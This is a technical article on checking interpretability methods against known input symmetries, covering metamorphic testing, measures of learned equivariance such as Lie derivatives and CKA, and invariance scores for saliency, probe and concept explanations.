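# Known input symmetries as tests of interpretability methods

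## What a known symmetry is and why it could check an interpretation

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. A neural network is a long numerical calculation arranged in layers. An image or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, each layer turns the list it receives into another, and the last layer gives an answer such as "cat" or "positive review". Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and the full vector of activations at one layer is the network's representation of that input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that developers design the training process, but training produces the network's mechanisms, which developers mostly do not understand.

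An interpretability method takes a network and an input and returns an explanation, such as a heat map over a photograph or a report that the concept "striped" is present at some layer. The network's answers are fairly easy to check against the labels people have given the photographs. But nobody has labelled what the layers represent, so a reader has little basis for judging the explanation except whether it sounds right.

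An explanation's plausibility is poor evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers often struggle to tell whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. They cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which annotators interpreted directions in the model's activation space by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. Other researchers found plausible explanations for directions they had picked arbitrarily. Researchers can check an explanation against a known mechanism if they build a small network with that mechanism planted inside, but such networks are rarely the ones people want to explain.

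The proposed substitute starts from what people do know about how the right answer behaves when the input changes. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after the cat is moved one pixel to the right, and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) use this case to introduce their test of explanations in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. If a method finds the concept "whiskers" in the original picture but not in the shifted one, the difference needs investigating. For text, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software testing, gives the example of a sentiment classifier, whose predicted label should stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym that keeps the sentiment. A "praise" feature that responds to "a superb film" but not to "an excellent film" would be suspect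 for the same reason. The tester also knows in advance that negation should change the label, as in "not a superb film".

### Symmetries, groups and orbits

A symmetry here is a transformation of the input whose effect on the correct answer the tester knows in advance. Usually the answer stays the same, but answer-changing transformations, such as negation, alter it in a known way. This definition is looser than the usual mathematical one, in which a symmetry always leaves something unchanged.

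Many useful symmetries form groups. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) introduces groups using the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Combining any two of these rotations gives another rotation in the set. For example, two quarter-turns make a half-turn. The 0-degree rotation does nothing, and each rotation can be undone by one in the set. Rotations are also associative, meaning that the bracketing of a chain of rotations doesn't change the result. These properties define a group.

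The orbit of an input is everything the group can turn it into. For example, the orbit of the Mona Lisa under rotations by multiples of 90 degrees is four pictures, one upright, one upside down and two on their sides. Other orbits are much larger. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) considers questions about graphs, which are nodes joined by lines. The numbering of the nodes carries no meaning, and a graph with 20 nodes has 20!, or about 2 × 10^18, numberings.

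Now let f be any function of the input x, such as a whole network, and let gx be the input after a transformation g from the group. The function is invariant if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every g and every x. A classifier that gives the same cat probability before and after the one-pixel shift is invariant to that shift, at least on that picture. The function is equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the transformation of the output that matches g. Suppose the network returns an outline of the cat instead of a label. Then the outline ought to move one pixel to the right along with the cat, and an unmoved outline would be an error. The prime matters because inputs and outputs can be different kinds of object, so that moving one and moving the other are different operations. If g′ does nothing, equivariance reduces to invariance.

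Paraphrases do not form an exact group, because rewording a reworded sentence does not reliably bring back the original, and small shifts of meaning add up. Tahmasebi and Weber avoid this by transforming the structured object behind the prompt (the node labels, the order of the answer options, the variable names in a program) and then writing the result in a fixed format, so the transformations do form an exact group. Free rewording has no such object behind it. A tester can still compare many versions of one sentence, but they are only loosely an "orbit", and someone has to check that each version keeps the original meaning.

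### The methods that need checking

A saliency map scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the prediction. For an image, it is usually shown as a heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used saliency methods did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. The maps from these methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that has no access to the model.

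A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. To build one, a researcher runs inputs with a known property (sentences in the past and present tense, say) through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains the classifier on them. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space. A concept activation vector, or CAV, is such a direction taken to stand for a concept such as "striped". The weakness of probes, according to Sharkey and colleagues, is that they detect correlation. A property can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which probes extracted information that was already in the word embeddings (the vectors that first encode each word) and that the network did not use during inference.

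A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a two-layer network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers don't need to list concepts in advance, because they name the features after training, typically by looking at the inputs that activate them. One well-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions lose some information, and when researchers substituted those of a 16-million-feature SAE for the original activations in GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

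SAEs also show most clearly why an outside check would be useful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. In further experiments, they compared fully trained SAEs with random baselines on the usual scores. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Scores that a random baseline can nearly match are very weak evidence that the trained features are real.

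### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago. They call it the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever tells the tester the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without an oracle. One of its examples is a faulty program for finding the shortest route between two points of a graph. The program returns a length of 34 for the route from c to a, which is hard to check on a large graph. But if the edges run both ways, the route from a to c must have the same length. And if the returned route passes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Chen and colleagues expose the bug by running the program on these other pairs of points, without knowing the true distance beforehand.

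*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) illustrates the method with a textbook example, the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can run the program on 1 and on π − 1. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. If they agree, the program could still be wrong, since one that returned zero for every input would also pass.

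Software testers call such identities metamorphic relations, which a 2018 review by Tse and Zhou with five co-authors defines as necessary properties of the target function. Breaking a relation therefore proves a fault, but satisfying it shows only that this particular fault did not appear. How many faults go undetected depends on the relations used. In *NOETHER*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark of 709 deliberately altered versions of machine-learning classifiers, on which existing relations caught 14.8%. They report that metamorphic testing entered the international software-testing standards in 2022, but see the search for good relations as the bottleneck. They propose deriving relations from a program's mathematical structure, including its symmetries, and one relation they obtain this way is rotation invariance for neural networks. Experts must still work out that structure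 by hand.

For language models, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrases, synonym swaps and changes of context as the typical relations, which are used to test the model's predictions. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied metamorphic testing to explanations. They trained 85 models on each of two tables of data, one of Californian house prices and one of wine quality, and kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best. They explained these models' predictions with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score how much each column of the table contributed to a prediction. One of their relations requires that a small change to the top-scored column move the prediction more than a small change to the bottom-scored one. It failed on 6% of the house-price cases and on 20 to 26%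 of the wine cases. Another requires that small changes to columns with scores near zero keep both the prediction and the explanation within a set tolerance. Between 26 and 33% of those columns failed this test.

The relations that Spieker and colleagues use test whether an explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour. They do not treat every violation as a failure of the explainer, since a column with a low average score can still matter in combination with others. The relations compare the explanation only with the model's own sensitivity, whereas a known symmetry would bring in a fact from outside the model. This makes a symmetry appealing as a check, but it also causes most of the difficulty in using one.

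### Four links from the answer to the explanation

To get from "this is still the same cat" to "this method is wrong", a tester needs a chain of four claims:

1. The transformation preserves the correct answer, or changes it in the stated way.
2. The model respects the transformation, so that its own output stays the same or changes to match.
3. The activations at the layer under study change in a known way.
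4. The explanation should therefore change in a known way.

Knowing how the answer behaves establishes only the first of these. The others concern the model and the method, and someone has to measure or prove them.

Models often fail to respect a symmetry that holds in the task. Renumbering a graph's nodes or renaming a program's variables leaves the problem unchanged, yet Tahmasebi and Weber describe language models that change their answers in both cases. They also prove that a tester cannot detect such changes by repeating the original question, because two models can agree on every response to one wording and still reach different decisions once their responses are averaged over the orbit. The tester has to run the transformed inputs. If the model's answer does change, a faithful explanation may have to change too, so an explanation that stays the same may be unfaithful. Crabbé and van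 der Schaar avoid this problem by considering only models that are already invariant, which is reasonable for architectures with the symmetry built in but excludes most uses of a language model.

A model's internal activations can change when its input is transformed, even if its output never does. Suppose a layer has two units whose values the next layer adds. If one input gives (3, 1) and its transformed version gives (1, 3), the output is 4 both times, but a probe that reads only the first unit correctly returns 3 and then 1. The change here follows a pattern, since the two values swap, but (3, 1) could also have become (0, 4) and the output would still be 4.

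Several recent papers describe this gap in real networks. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) studies transformers (the architecture behind most language models) as they learn a classification task from examples in the prompt. It notes that a network can carry out an equivariant procedure in arbitrarily rotated internal coordinates, so its predictions are correct and equivariant while its activations look disordered. Its remedy is to enforce the symmetry at every layer. *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights* (2026) separates the symmetry of the function a network computes from the symmetry visible inside the network, which it treats as depending on which internal quantity the researcher examines.

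If a vision model is not invariant to rotation, the same image produces different activations at each angle, and *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a faithful SAE would then need several directions for what a person would call one feature. A test that expected a single feature to stay active at every angle would penalize an accurate SAE. The paper instead assumes that activations transform approximately linearly, ψ(gx) ≈ ρ(g)ψ(x), where ψ(x) is the representation and ρ(g) is a matrix that depends only on the transformation. Probes, CAVs and SAEs read a layer's activations, so testing them this way requires checking whether such a matrix exists for that layer. Saliency methods that use only the relation between input and output don't need this check.

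How an explanation should respond to a symmetry depends on the type of explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of an electrocardiogram, the electrical trace of a heartbeat, shifted in time so that whatever runs off one end reappears at the other. The heartbeat is the same, and an invariant model classifies it as abnormal both times. A saliency map should shift by the same amount as the signal, because the part that matters to the prediction has moved. A list of the concepts present should not change, nor should a list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar score methods against these expectations and find that existing methods sometimes fall short. In one case, an invariant model assigned a picture of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after the transformation, but Gradient SHAP, a saliency method, produced a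 clearly different explanation.

The rule for concepts is harder to state than the rule for saliency maps. A feature for "cat" should stay active as the cat moves across the picture, but a feature for "cat in the left half" should switch off once the cat has crossed the middle. Both are good features, so the tester has to decide which one the method has found before deciding what would count as a failure.

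Relying on symmetries also raises more general objections. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability through the transformations under which an explanation keeps its meaning. The proposal covers transformations of the model's internal description as well as of its inputs, but the two objections to it also apply to input symmetries alone. The first is that nobody has explained how a broken symmetry leads to a concrete failure of an existing method. The second is a streetlight effect, in which researchers pick symmetries that make sense to people and may then miss structure in the model that ignores those symmetries but still drives its behaviour. For example, if a language model's answer depends on how the nodes of a graph are numbered, an explanation that smoothed this dependence away would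 be invariant but would omit something that affects the answer.

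## Confirming that the symmetry holds in the task and in the model

Whether a transformation is a symmetry depends on the question being asked about the input. Turning a photograph of a standing horse upside down doesn't change the answer to "Is there a horse?", but it does change the answer to "Is the horse upright?" A tester therefore has to fix the question before choosing the transformation. When testing an explanation based on a concept, the question is whether that concept applies to the input. A probe for "horse" and a probe for "upright" on the same layer should therefore respond differently when the photograph is turned.

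### Which answers survive which transformations

Translating an object, or moving it within the frame, doesn't change its category unless part of it goes over the edge. If the task asks for a position, such as the location of a tumour in a scan, the correct answer moves with the object.

Rotation keeps the category of most objects, but it turns a 6 into a 9. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, left the digit 9 out of their rotated data for this reason. Even where a rotation preserves the label, it can produce pictures unlike those in the training data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained a classifier to tell a dataset's original images from copies turned by a random number of quarter-turns. It was right 50.2% of the time on microscope slides of tissue, which is chance level,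 and 87.6% of the time on photographs of aircraft. The second score is about the best possible, since a quarter of the random turns are zero degrees and leave the image unchanged. Ordinary photographs therefore give a model little opportunity to learn that an upside-down aircraft is still an aircraft.

Reflecting an image left to right is harmless for most animals and furniture, but it makes text hard to read, turns b into d, and makes left hands look like right hands. Reflecting an image top to bottom produces scenes that cameras rarely record.

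Resizing an object in an image preserves its category as long as enough detail remains, but changes the correct answers to questions about its size or distance. Shrinking also discards pixels, so enlarging the image afterward can't fully restore the original.

Permutation reorders items whose order carries no meaning, such as the nodes of a graph or the options of a multiple-choice question. When answer options are reordered, the model should choose the same option under its new letter. The symmetry fails if one option refers to others by position ("both A and B"). It also fails for the words of a sentence, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about tissue slides, found that moving the options lowered accuracy. On its benchmark, always choosing the most frequent letter would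 score 40.7%, so a model can gain some accuracy from the letters alone.

### Interpolation and borders

Quarter-turns and reflections of a square image only move pixels. At other angles, the new pixel positions fall between the old ones, and software fills them by averaging neighbours, which blurs fine detail. The corners of the image also rotate out of the frame, leaving blank wedges. Turning an image by 45 degrees and back therefore doesn't return the original.

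This damage shows up as error even in a network that respects the symmetry by design. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) found zero error in a rotation-equivariant network at a quarter-turn, but at about 115 degrees the features differed from the predicted ones by 13% of their size. *REViT-v2* (2026) reports a similar effect in an untrained network designed around rotations in steps of 45 degrees. The error starts at the first layer, and the paper attributes it to interpolation.

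The blank wedges are a particular problem when testing explanations, because a saliency map that highlights a wedge may be faithful to the model. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) avoided wedges in photographs by using only quarter-turns. They could use angles from 10 to 90 degrees for handwritten characters on plain white backgrounds, because the white corners added by rotation match the background.

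If a test needs other angles, the tester can estimate the damage by measuring the error in the raw pixels before and after the rotation. Schlesinger and colleagues did this and found that their equivariant network's error was about three times the pixel error, because its filters amplified the damage. An error only slightly above the pixel error is therefore weak evidence against a model.

### Paraphrase as an approximate symmetry

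Rewording has no exact inverse, and there is also no exact standard for when two texts count as the same. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) notes that no definition of a paraphrase is universally accepted. The definitions it collects range from texts with the same meaning to sentences that appear in similar contexts. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022), a review, describes a stricter standard, two-way entailment, under which each text must follow from the other. Human judgments vary too. For *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), 20 or 21 trained annotators judged each passage pair in a set from news interviews, and they still differed on whether a pair contained a paraphrase.

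Whether an edit preserves the correct output depends on the task. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* gives an example in which "The acting was superb" becomes "The acting was good". This edit preserves the correct label for a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, but it may change the correct rating for a model that predicts stars.

People or a second model have to check that a reworded question keeps its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase questions and then to judge whether each version asked for exactly the same information. A separate entailment model also had to score each pair at least 0.75 in both directions. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92 to 98% of cases.

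Looser filters let real changes of meaning through. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing* set its entailment threshold at 0.08 to keep more test cases, and added a fluency check. One of its examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which passes both filters. A sentiment classifier that changed its answer here would arguably be right. Using no filter is worse. When the study deleted influential words from film reviews, the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language model, changed in 17.6% of cases before filtering and 1.7% after.

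### Measuring the model's output

A model can be equally accurate on original and transformed inputs without being invariant. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right in each of two wordings may get ten of them right only in the first wording and ten others only in the second.

Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in 13 language models, the most capable of which were from the GPT-4.1 generation. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But on up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted, for factual questions) differed from the majority verdict across all wordings, and up to 47% of questions received at least two different verdicts. These figures understate the instability, because two different wrong answers to a factual question receive the same verdict.

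More recent evidence supports this, at least for specialised models. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* tested four pathology systems and found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase, although 8 to 23% of the answers changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) seems more reassuring, but only about the overall rate of each choice. It asked four models what they would protect first in a series of dilemmas, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain, and found no statistically reliable shift in these rates across 262 reworded prompts. Individual reversals could still cancel out, and the paper warns that its result does not cover arbitrary rewording.

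A tester can get a finer measurement from the model's probabilities or from its logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues compare the probabilities for x and gx using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They compare the logits using half the squared distance between f(x) and f(gx). The logit measure is stricter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measure should match the quantity that the explanation method explains, because a saliency map for a logit can change even if the probabilities don't.

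A test of the model's symmetry also has to present the transformed input without the original. Qiu and colleagues gave six vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, rotated photographs beside the originals and asked them to name the object in the rotated ones. All six scored 100%, but they could have named the object from the upright original, so these scores are poor evidence of rotation invariance.

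### Fitting a map between representations

A stable output leaves open what happens at the layer that a probe or an SAE reads. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced a direct way to find out. Let φ(x) be the representation of image x at some layer. The method looks for a matrix A and a vector b, the same for all images, such that

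φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b.

The tester runs the network on many images and their transformed copies, records the layer's activations for both sets, fits A and b by regression, and checks the fit on new images. If A is the identity matrix and b is zero, the layer is invariant.

The result means little unless the map is simple. If a layer keeps all the information in an image, some map always exists, because one could reconstruct the image from the layer's activations, transform it and run the network on the transformed image. Such a complicated map would not help predict what a linear probe should return.

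Fitting A also needs care because it can be very large. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps with about a million coefficients to 1,000 images, using an older type of hand-designed image feature. Ordinary regression overfitted so badly that it couldn't recover even the effect of a half-turn, which only makes the features swap places. Letting each output feature depend on only five input features fixed the overfitting and gave zero error for the half-turn.

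They then studied AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It is convolutional, meaning that it slides the same small filters across the whole image. Its first guess was wrong for 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs turned by 90 degrees. To compensate for the turn, they inserted a fitted map after the first convolutional layer, which cut the error to 44%. A map inserted after the fifth and last convolutional layer cut it only to 53%, so deeper layers followed the rotation less exactly.

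Left-right flips needed no correction, with an error of 44%. By the fifth layer, 99.6% of the channels (each channel is one filter's responses across the image) were approximately invariant to a left-right flip, but only 22% were approximately invariant to a quarter-turn. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one symmetry holds for another, even at the same layer of the same network.

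From the third layer onward, the map that reproduced the activations most closely did not preserve the classification best. The fit should therefore be checked against whatever the explanation method uses from the layer. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) says that the map-fitting method needs a separate optimisation for each layer and is hard to interpret. It also argues that the method is limited to convolutional layers because it needs a spatial correspondence.

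### The Lie derivative

Continuous transformations, such as rotation by any angle, allow a measurement without fitting. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use the rate at which a function breaks the symmetry as the transformation begins. Let gₜ be a rotation of the input by angle t, and g′ₜ the matching rotation of the output. The Lie derivative of f at x is

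Lf(x) = d/dt [(g′ₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)], taken at t = 0.

The Lie derivative Lf(x) measures how fast the result moves away from f(x) when we turn the input by a tiny angle, run the function, and turn the output back. It is zero for an equivariant function. The score for "cat" has no orientation to turn back, so its Lie derivative is the rate at which the score changes with the angle. Gruver and colleagues average the squared length of Lf(x) over a dataset, divide by the number of outputs, and call the result the local equivariance error.

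The measure can also trace an error to particular layers. If layer f follows layer h, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

where df is the matrix of f's derivatives at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces. The second is the error that arrives from h, after f has amplified or damped it. Repeating the step through the network gives each layer's contribution, though contributions from different layers can partly cancel.

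Because the Lie derivative is a local measure, a small average error does not guarantee a small error under a large rotation or shift. Gruver and colleagues point out that exact equivariance to all translations would include shifts by 75% of an image, which is not necessarily desirable. The Lie derivative does not apply to reflections, permutations or paraphrases, because they cannot be made arbitrarily small.

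### Why convolutional networks are not exactly shift-equivariant

A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting an image by one pixel should shift the filter's responses by one pixel too. Real convolutional networks deviate from this for several reasons.

One is downsampling, which shrinks the grid of activations between layers. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the first. The result is 0, 0, 0. If the input shifts by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the result is 1, 1, 1, so every value has changed. This is called aliasing, and it happens when a pattern too fine for the new grid turns into a false coarse pattern. Averaging neighbours before downsampling gives 0.5 everywhere in both cases. Blur-Pool, a remedy Zhang proposed in 2019, is based on this idea.

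A grid M pixels wide can represent at most M/2 cycles across the image, so halving the grid's width halves that limit. A component whose frequency n is above the new limit then appears at a false lower frequency, Alias(n). Gruver and colleagues show that if the image moves by a distance b, this component moves by b × Alias(n)/n, which can be in the opposite direction. They also prove that the resulting error grows with the square of the gap between the true and false frequencies.

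Activation functions, the non-linear functions that a network applies to each value, also cause aliasing, because they create new high frequencies. The resulting error appears when the input shifts by a fraction of a pixel, so a test that uses only whole-pixel shifts misses it. Activation functions treat each position separately, so shifting their input by a whole pixel shifts their output by the same amount.

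Padding breaks the symmetry at the borders. A filter centred on an edge pixel needs values from outside the image, and networks usually supply zeros. As an object approaches the edge, more of these zeros enter the calculation of its features. Deeper layers draw on larger areas of the image, so the effect spreads inward. In AlexNet, the last three layers also have separate weights for each position, and this design does not guarantee that the final label is shift-invariant.

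These departures are large enough to remove the advantage that convolutional networks were expected to have over vision transformers, which have no comparable symmetry built in. Gruver and colleagues measured translation error in 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower error, but at a given accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly. In the transformers, much of the error came from the step that cuts the image into patches. Blur-Pool reduced the error in one convolutional network, but larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more.

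### When the hidden transformation is unknown

The Lie derivative requires the tester to specify how a hidden layer should transform. Gruver and colleagues assume that activations in image-like layers rotate as the image does. Schlesinger and colleagues give a counterexample, a Sobel filter that responds to left-to-right changes in brightness. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's responses too, but it also flips their signs, because dark-to-light edges become light-to-dark ones. A test based on the assumed rule would measure a large error even though the change is fully predictable.

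Their alternative uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), an existing measure of similarity between representations. For a set of test inputs, the tester computes the dot product between the activations of every pair and puts the results in a table K. The transformed inputs give a second table, K_g. After centring both tables,

CKA = ⟨K, K_g⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K_g‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line removes differences of overall size. If the transformation only rotates or reflects the activation space, the tables are identical and CKA is 1, whichever rotation it was. A value below 1 rules out this kind of equivariance. A value of 1 does not prove equivariance, because the tables ignore which particular rule the activations followed.

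Schlesinger and colleagues compared the measures on four networks that process sets of points. The Lie-derivative error was highest, at 1.00, for a network with exact rotation symmetry, and lowest, at 0.25, for an untrained network whose output was nearly constant. CKA ranked the networks correctly, with 1 − CKA equal to 0 for the symmetric network, 0.009 for one trained with augmentation, 0.042 for one trained without it, and 0.46 for the untrained one.

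CKA has limitations too. When the researchers downsampled a feature map carelessly, the true equivariance error rose from 0.13 to 0.22, but CKA stayed at about 0.999. CKA also doesn't return the map between the two sets of activations, which the tester needs to predict a probe's output. It is better suited to screening many layers quickly, while Lenc and Vedaldi's method can be reserved for the layer that the explanation uses.

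### Learned and built-in symmetry

A designer can build a symmetry into a network by weight-tying, which means reusing the same weights for each transformed version of the input. Data augmentation is more common, but it encourages the symmetry without enforcing it.

Moskalev and colleagues compared weight-tying with augmentation on small networks trained on 10,000 handwritten digits in four orientations. Accuracy was almost the same, at 94.6% with weight-tying and 94.0% with augmentation, but the logit error was 0 for the weight-tied network and 98.6 for the augmented one. In the augmented network's second-to-last layer, different orientations of one digit could be far apart and still fall inside the region for the correct class, so training on the labels did not push them closer together. The augmented network's saliency maps also differed across orientations, with a similarity of 0.17 after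 realignment, compared with 1.00 for the weight-tied network.

The learned invariance was also fragile. When the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the augmented network quickly became less invariant, while the tied network stayed invariant. Gruver and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in full-sized models, which were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on unfamiliar medical images. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

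In Moskalev and colleagues' experiment, adding a direct penalty for changes in the logits reduced the logit error to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to every change in the input, including changes that mattered. A low invariance error can therefore mean that a network responds weakly to all changes in its input.

Results from one small network don't show that augmentation must fail. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that augmentation and built-in constraints lead to the same best solution for networks without activation functions, trained with squared error. The paper says that this generally does not carry over to more complicated networks, but cites experiments suggesting that such networks may still learn invariance from enough data. In Schlesinger and colleagues' experiments on six tasks and several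 architectures, augmentation increased equivariance in the final layer on most tasks, but not on colouring grey images.

Symmetry built into a network also needs checking, because it may not extend to the output. Hölzl and colleagues built quarter-turn symmetry into a modern convolutional network and tested it on nine datasets. Trained from scratch, it beat the ordinary version by 10.3 percentage points on average, while rotation augmentation made the ordinary version 7.7 points worse. After pre-training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the ordinary version led by 2.8 points. In the best symmetric design, only the layers before the final classifier were equivariant. The classifier had separate weights for each orientation. Replacing them with their average lowered accuracy by 9.2 points without pre-training and 4.9 with it, so the classifier was using the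 differences between them. A tester who relied on the label "equivariant" would wrongly expect the network's predictions to be invariant.

A partly symmetric system can also break the symmetry on its input side. *EquiVLA* (2026) studied GR00T N1.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. If the scene rotates, the arm's movement should rotate with it. The original model had an average equivariance error of 7.75. Using a symmetric action component reduced this to 0.84, and the paper attributes the remaining error to the visual component, which lacked this symmetry.

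### What pretrained models do across their layers

Qiu and colleagues tested the visual components of several recent models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which many other systems use to process images. They compared the features of a character with those of its rotated copy by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Similarity was high for rotations up to about 30 degrees and then fell in every model, most steeply in DINOv2, so the features are not invariant. They could still be equivariant, since a predictable change of direction also lowers the cosine. Testing for this would require a fitted map or CKA.

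A quarter-turn applies the same operation to every image, but each free paraphrase changes its sentence differently, so no single matrix can be fitted to paraphrasing. Researchers instead measure how similar a model's representations of paraphrases are. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that this similarity was low in a language model's early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Random pairs of sentences had a similarity of zero throughout.

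In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), rewording a query substantially changed probe results for Gemma-2, especially in earlier layers, but had little effect at any layer of Llama-3.1. The choice of layer could therefore determine whether a paraphrase test appears to succeed on Gemma-2.

Closeness alone is also too weak a test, because a layer that mapped every sentence to the same point would be perfectly invariant and contain no information about meaning. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) therefore requires paraphrases to lie close together and sentences with different meanings to lie apart.

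### Measurements to make before testing an explanation

Suppose a tester wants to use quarter-turns to check a probe for "horse" in a vision model. Learned symmetry can weaken on unfamiliar data, so the tester has to measure the symmetry on the same images they will use in the test.

1. Choose images for which the turn preserves the answer. Quarter-turns need no interpolation. For a text model, this is the point at which people or a second model check the paraphrases.
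2. Run the model on each version separately and record the probabilities or logits. Set a tolerance in advance, and count the images whose output stays within it in all four orientations.
3. Fit a map between the original and turned activations at the probe's layer, using other images, and check it on the test images. Repeat the comparison with the pairs shuffled, to see what score arises by chance. Check also that images with different content remain distinguishable.

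If the output is stable and a simple map fits, the tester can work out how the probe should respond and then test it. If the output is stable but no simple map fits, a change in the probe's answer may come from the layer rather than from a fault in the probe.

If the transformation changes the model's output for some images, the tester can exclude those images but should report how many, since the result then applies only to images for which the output stays the same.

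## Working out what the explanation should do, and scoring it

Once a tester knows that a model respects a symmetry, they can predict how a faithful explanation should respond when the symmetry is applied to the input, then measure how far the actual explanation departs from that prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar provide scores for measuring this gap and prove which methods must pass. They start from a model f that is exactly invariant under a finite group G.

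### The two scores

We write e(x) for the explanation that a method returns for the input x, which is a list of values. A saliency map has one value for each part of the input. An example-importance method gives each training example a score for how much it influenced the prediction. A concept-based method gives a yes or no for each concept.

For explanations that should stay the same, the score is

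Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)],

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, the sum runs over all of them, and s measures how similar two explanations are. For explanations that should change to match the input, it is

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g′e(x)].

As with the shifted heartbeat, saliency maps should shift with the input, so they get the Equiv score, and g′ is g. Example-based and concept-based explanations should stay the same, so they get the Inv score. Shifting a test image doesn't move the training examples, and Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that it doesn't change the information in the image, so the same concepts should be present.

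For explanations made of real numbers, s is the cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so a saliency map whose values all doubled after a shift would still score 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar accept this because doubling preserves the ranking of the pixels and the ratio between any two of them. For yes-or-no explanations, s is the fraction of entries that agree.

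Every group contains the transformation that does nothing, and comparing an explanation with itself normally adds 1 to the sum, which matters when the group is small. A square image has eight symmetries, counting rotations and reflections, so a method would still score about 0.125 even if its other seven maps were unrelated to the predicted ones.

Other groups are far too large for the full sum. A cloud of 1,000 points has 1,000! orderings, so Crabbé and van der Schaar average over 50 random ones. With 1,000 test inputs, this gives 50,000 comparisons. If these are treated as independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the average is off by more than 0.02 at less than 1 in 10,000. For their smallest test set, of 433 molecules, the bound is about 2.6%. The bound applies only to the average, so a method that failed badly on a few of the 1,000! orderings would almost certainly pass.

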